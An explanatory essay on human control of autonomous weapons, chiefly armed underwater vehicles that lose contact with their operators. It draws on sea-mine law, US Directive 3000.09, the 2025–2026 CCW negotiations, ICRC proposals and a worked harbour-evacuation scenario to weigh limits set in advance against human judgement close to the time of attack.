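A commander can approve a particular attack after looking at the target, which soldiers often call having a human "in the loop". A commander can also supervise a weapon that picks its own targets and stop it if necessary, which soldiers often call having a human "on the loop". Or a commander can authorise a class of attacks in advance, such as any attack on an enemy warship in a given stretch of sea before Friday.

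Once the link is lost, people can neither give new approval nor supervise. A supervisor consents by staying silent, so ten seconds of silence before impact count as consent only if the link was working and the supervisor could have objected. After the link is lost, only the authority that people gave beforehand still applies, so states disagree about how much it may cover and how long it may last.

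### How authority goes out of date

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) describes how autonomy would let armed underwater vehicles lie in wait far longer than before. In that time, a government's aims or military strategy may change, or the war may end, while a vehicle that nobody can reach keeps following its old orders. Its owners also couldn't tell whether it was working properly or someone had interfered with it. UNIDIR asks how a commander could exercise responsibility for such a vehicle, and how anyone could verify that control.

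Better underwater modems would not ensure that operators can reach a vehicle, because navies often prefer it to stay silent. A vehicle that doesn't communicate is harder to detect, jam or take over, but it can't receive new orders or report its position. UNIDIR concludes that the vehicle's greatest strategic advantage is also the greatest cause for concern.

A simple calculation shows how quickly authority can go stale. Suppose that each day brings a 3 percent chance of some event, such as a ceasefire, that would make the commander withdraw permission to attack. The chance that the permission is still valid after *T* days is

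$$P(T) = 0.97^T$$

The chance that the order is still right is 74 percent after ten days and 40 percent after 30. A commander could be right to give an order that is more likely than not to be wrong a month later.

An armed AUV's need for silence interferes less with recall than with verification. Navies have long sent very-low-frequency radio broadcasts to submerged submarines, which can receive them near the surface without transmitting. An armed AUV could receive an order to cancel its attack in the same way, but the sender would not know whether the order had arrived unless the AUV transmitted.

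### Sea mines as a precedent

For more than a century, navies have used weapons they cannot recall. A 1907 treaty, the Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines, sets different rules for sea mines depending on whether they can move.

Under the treaty, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. This is an early rule about losing control of a weapon. UNIDIR instead counts the hour from deployment. Anchored mines have no such time limit, but they must become harmless if they break loose. If a state stops watching its anchored mines, it must warn shipping about the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

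A loose mine in a current of half a metre per second drifts 1.8 km in an hour, and an anchored mine stays where its owner put it, so people can know roughly where the danger is. But an AUV travelling at 1.5 metres per second could cover nearly 3,900 km in 30 days. The logic of the 1907 rules suggests giving such a vehicle either a very short period of authority or a firm boundary.

The American Mark 60 Captor, a torpedo tethered underwater, is a closer comparison. It lay dormant until it detected a ship that matched one of its stored signatures. Nobody updated those signatures after deployment, although a ship's sound changes as its parts wear or are refitted. UNIDIR asks whether the Captor raised few concerns about human control because it could hardly move.

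States have been willing to accept mines, but that does not show that the rules protected civilians. Mines from the Second World War kept sinking ships after 1945. Mines are also a precedent only if the law treats an armed uncrewed vehicle as a weapon. If it counts as a vessel, it has a warship's duties, including searching for shipwrecked people after a battle and sparing an enemy that surrenders. UNIDIR thinks autonomous vehicles are unlikely to be able to do either.

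### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a person has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed vehicle and communications are degraded or lost, it must not start selecting targets itself. UNIDIR notes that few other states had published their restrictions.

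This clause does not cover autonomous weapons, which the directive also allowed, though most needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use. If an enemy jams the link, a drone that relies on a pilot to choose its targets may not begin choosing them itself, but a drone designed from the start to choose targets could, with senior approval, do so without any link.

The 2012 version of the directive required weapons to complete an engagement within a time that matched the commander's intentions. The department's January 2023 revision added limits on geographic area and other operational constraints. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or obtain further input from its operator, so it must end the engagement if nobody can be reached.

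Both versions require weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither requires a person to approve each attack, so commanders can satisfy the policy by authorising force in advance if they set suitable limits.

### What states have negotiated

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. In its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), these are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The draft contains several measures that would matter when the link is lost:

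- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time, "and/or" it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it automatically.
- It should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

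The "and/or" matters because operators cannot switch off a weapon they cannot reach, but a timer still could, as it does in an unanchored mine. The restriction on mission parameters is a legal version of the preset limits on an adaptive vehicle.

Some of these measures became weaker during 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the talks on 1 September (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the chair proposed dropping the limit on the number of engagements because states disagreed about whether it was necessary. Türkiye supported this, arguing that nobody can usefully fix the number in advance when several vehicles operate together. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for binding rules, replied that a weapon capable of unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. It also regretted that the perimeter and target restriction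 in an earlier draft was gone.

Türkiye also wanted weapons to have more freedom to change their own parameters, since they might need to defend themselves or finish a mission while communications are degraded. It asked the chair to restore a phrase applying the restriction on such changes only "while active in an operational context". This would not help a jammed weapon, because jamming happens during operations. Türkiye's alternative, under which a person could authorise the later use of a modified weapon instead of each modification, would make a bigger difference. For a vehicle already out of contact, that person would have to give permission before knowing what the change would be.

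States also disagreed about which weapons the rules should cover. The draft excluded weapons for which people had determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway gave the example of a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the attack, so that choosing a target would not be enough to exempt a weapon. Israel objected that a human who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgement. China pointed out that the operator of a passively triggered weapon cannot know the exact moment of attack.

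Suppose a commander selects a specific enemy truck as a target at noon, and a drone with no link to its operators finds it at six in the evening, parked outside a school. The rules for autonomous weapons would not apply under Israel's view, but they might under Brazil's, because nobody had determined that the attack would happen beside a school. The general laws of war would apply either way.

Stop Killer Robots accepted that human control does not mean constant direct control, and none of the campaigners' proposals requires somebody to steer the weapon the whole time. The United States argued that control can include measures taken before use. The campaigners and the United States differ over how strict those measures should be and whether they should be legally binding.

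In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks states for two further limits. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects can be lawful targets only because of how they are used, which can change before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus carrying troops may be a lawful target at noon but soon go back to carrying only civilians.

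### What the consensus amounts to

The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A later United Nations transcript records that Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report left out some of the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

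Supporters then tried to secure those negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft by the end of 2027.

On 21 November, the CCW's review conference adopted a mandate that falls short of treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will work on an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only after that whether it will be binding. The CCW works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed to negotiating a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing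 law was enough. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives an idea of how many governments want a treaty, although JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting one or being open to negotiating it. The number does not measure how strict a treaty they would accept, since a government could support a binding instrument and still want long missions without contact.

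### The case for limits set in advance

Governments authorised force in advance long before they had autonomous weapons. Naval commanders were often out of contact, so their superiors gave them broad freedom to carry out their missions. A person who authorises an attack in advance may also have an advantage over a pilot watching a shaky picture seconds before impact, because they have time to study the area, consult a lawyer and choose targets unlikely to be near civilians.

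Every weapon has some delay between the decision to fire and the effect. A gunner can't call back a shell, and some missiles fly for an hour or more. On one view, an armed vehicle out of contact differs from these weapons only in degree, and people control it by restricting where, when and what it may attack. Unlike an operator's veto, these restrictions still work when the enemy jams the link.

Armed forces also have a real need to be able to attack without fresh approval, because a jammer could stop every attack that required it. The UN Secretary-General's report *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025) says such interference is leading armed forces to add AI to uncrewed vehicles.

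The record of existing autonomous weapons offers some support, but it comes from favourable conditions. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that armed forces have used them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there were no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening. Past performance under them is weak evidence of how an unsupervised weapon would perform in a busy harbour.

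### The case for judgement near the time of attack

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The expected harm and the advantage can both change after launch. A bridge may be a vital target while an enemy column is approaching it, but have no military value days later, when the column has crossed and families are using the bridge to flee.

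A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. Supporters of advance authority can reply that a commander with no link to the vehicle cannot learn this, and that the law judges people on the information they had. This reply is much weaker if the commander sent the vehicle out knowing that no such information could arrive. The same protocol requires those planning an attack to take feasible precautions, which may include shortening the mission.

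The comparison with naval commanders has a similar weakness, because their superiors delegated decisions to a person who could see what was happening and use judgement. In June 1815, six months after Britain and the United States signed a peace treaty, the American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a ship of the British East India Company, near Java. The British commander said the war was over. The American captain, Lewis Warrington, suspected a trick and attacked, but he gave the ship back once he confirmed the news.

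People out of contact can make terrible mistakes too. But somebody could tell Warrington about the peace, and he could act on the news once he believed it. An autonomous weapon might have no way to receive such a message, and UNIDIR adds that sensors still have great difficulty recognising the various ways a ship can surrender.

### A harbour that fills with ferries

Suppose a navy sends an armed AUV to watch the approach to an enemy harbour. Its orders allow it to attack landing ships at most twice in ten days, within a 5 km by 5 km square. About ten civilian ships pass through the square each day. The software mistakes one civilian ship in 1,000 for a landing ship, so the chance that it misidentifies at least one during the mission is about 10 percent.

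The link fails on the second day. On the fifth, the city begins to evacuate by sea, and civilian traffic rises to 400 ships a day. Over the last six days, 2,400 civilian ships pass through, and the chance of at least one wrong identification is 91 percent. All these numbers are invented, but readers can use them to judge each limit separately.

| Limit | Effect once the evacuation begins |
|---|---|
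| Landing ships only | Excludes ferries, apart from an average of 2.4 wrong identifications |
| A 5 km square | None, because the civilians have come to the square |
| Ten days | Leaves six days of danger, whereas a four-day limit would have left none |
| Two attacks | Lowers the average number of attacks on civilian ships from 2.4 to 1.6 |

The last row assumes that neither of the two attacks is used on a real landing ship. It shows why campaigners care about the number of engagements. A cap stops a bad assumption from causing repeated deaths, although it can't prevent the first mistake.

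The commander could also have made the authority conditional on what the AUV observes, for example by having it lapse once the AUV has counted more than 30 ships in a day. If the 400 ships are evenly spread, the AUV reaches that number in less than two hours, and the chance of a wrong identification before then is about 3 percent instead of 91 percent. This applies execution monitoring to the commander's assumptions. The AUV can give up its permission to attack but can never extend it.

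A navy might refuse to include the condition because an enemy who learned about it could disarm the AUV by sending out 31 fishing boats. The condition would also miss a single landing ship carrying 600 evacuees. The software would identify the ship correctly, and even the ICRC's restriction on targets would not exclude it, because a landing ship is a military objective by nature. Whether sinking it would be excessive depends on the people on board, and nobody could have weighed their lives at launch because they had not boarded yet.

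Advance limits can therefore prevent many wrong attacks, but they can't replace the judgement about the evacuees. If a commander can foresee that civilians might enter the area and that the vehicle could not detect them, the authority to attack should expire before they could arrive. Where that isn't possible, the vehicle should not have permission to attack. The UN draft's ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit supports this approach, although states would surely disagree about how much a commander has to foresee.

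### Encounters between states

An unreachable vehicle could also attack another state's forces by accident. UNIDIR warns that such an attack, in peacetime or a tense period, could lead to retaliation and a wider conflict. It also suggests that uncrewed vehicles may seem more threatening than crewed ones, because a state that risks no sailors may behave more aggressively. Other states can't easily observe activity under water, which makes suspicion more likely.

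Navies have rules for encounters between crewed warships. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks. In 2021, the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military vehicles.

The older rules assume that someone on board can answer a signal. If nobody can reach the vehicle, its designers have to programme the response before departure. States could agree, for example, that an uncrewed vehicle will turn away from another country's warship and not fire first outside a declared conflict. A captain who meets one could then predict its behaviour without knowing who sent it. But such a rule would be hard to verify because it depends on software that no navy wants to show others.

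States could also agree to report armed vehicles they have lost, much as the 1907 convention requires them to warn shipping about mines they no longer watch. A warning could prevent a collision or a mistaken attack, but it would also reveal where the vehicle had been operating. Navies would be most reluctant to give warnings in contested waters, where other ships would need them most.
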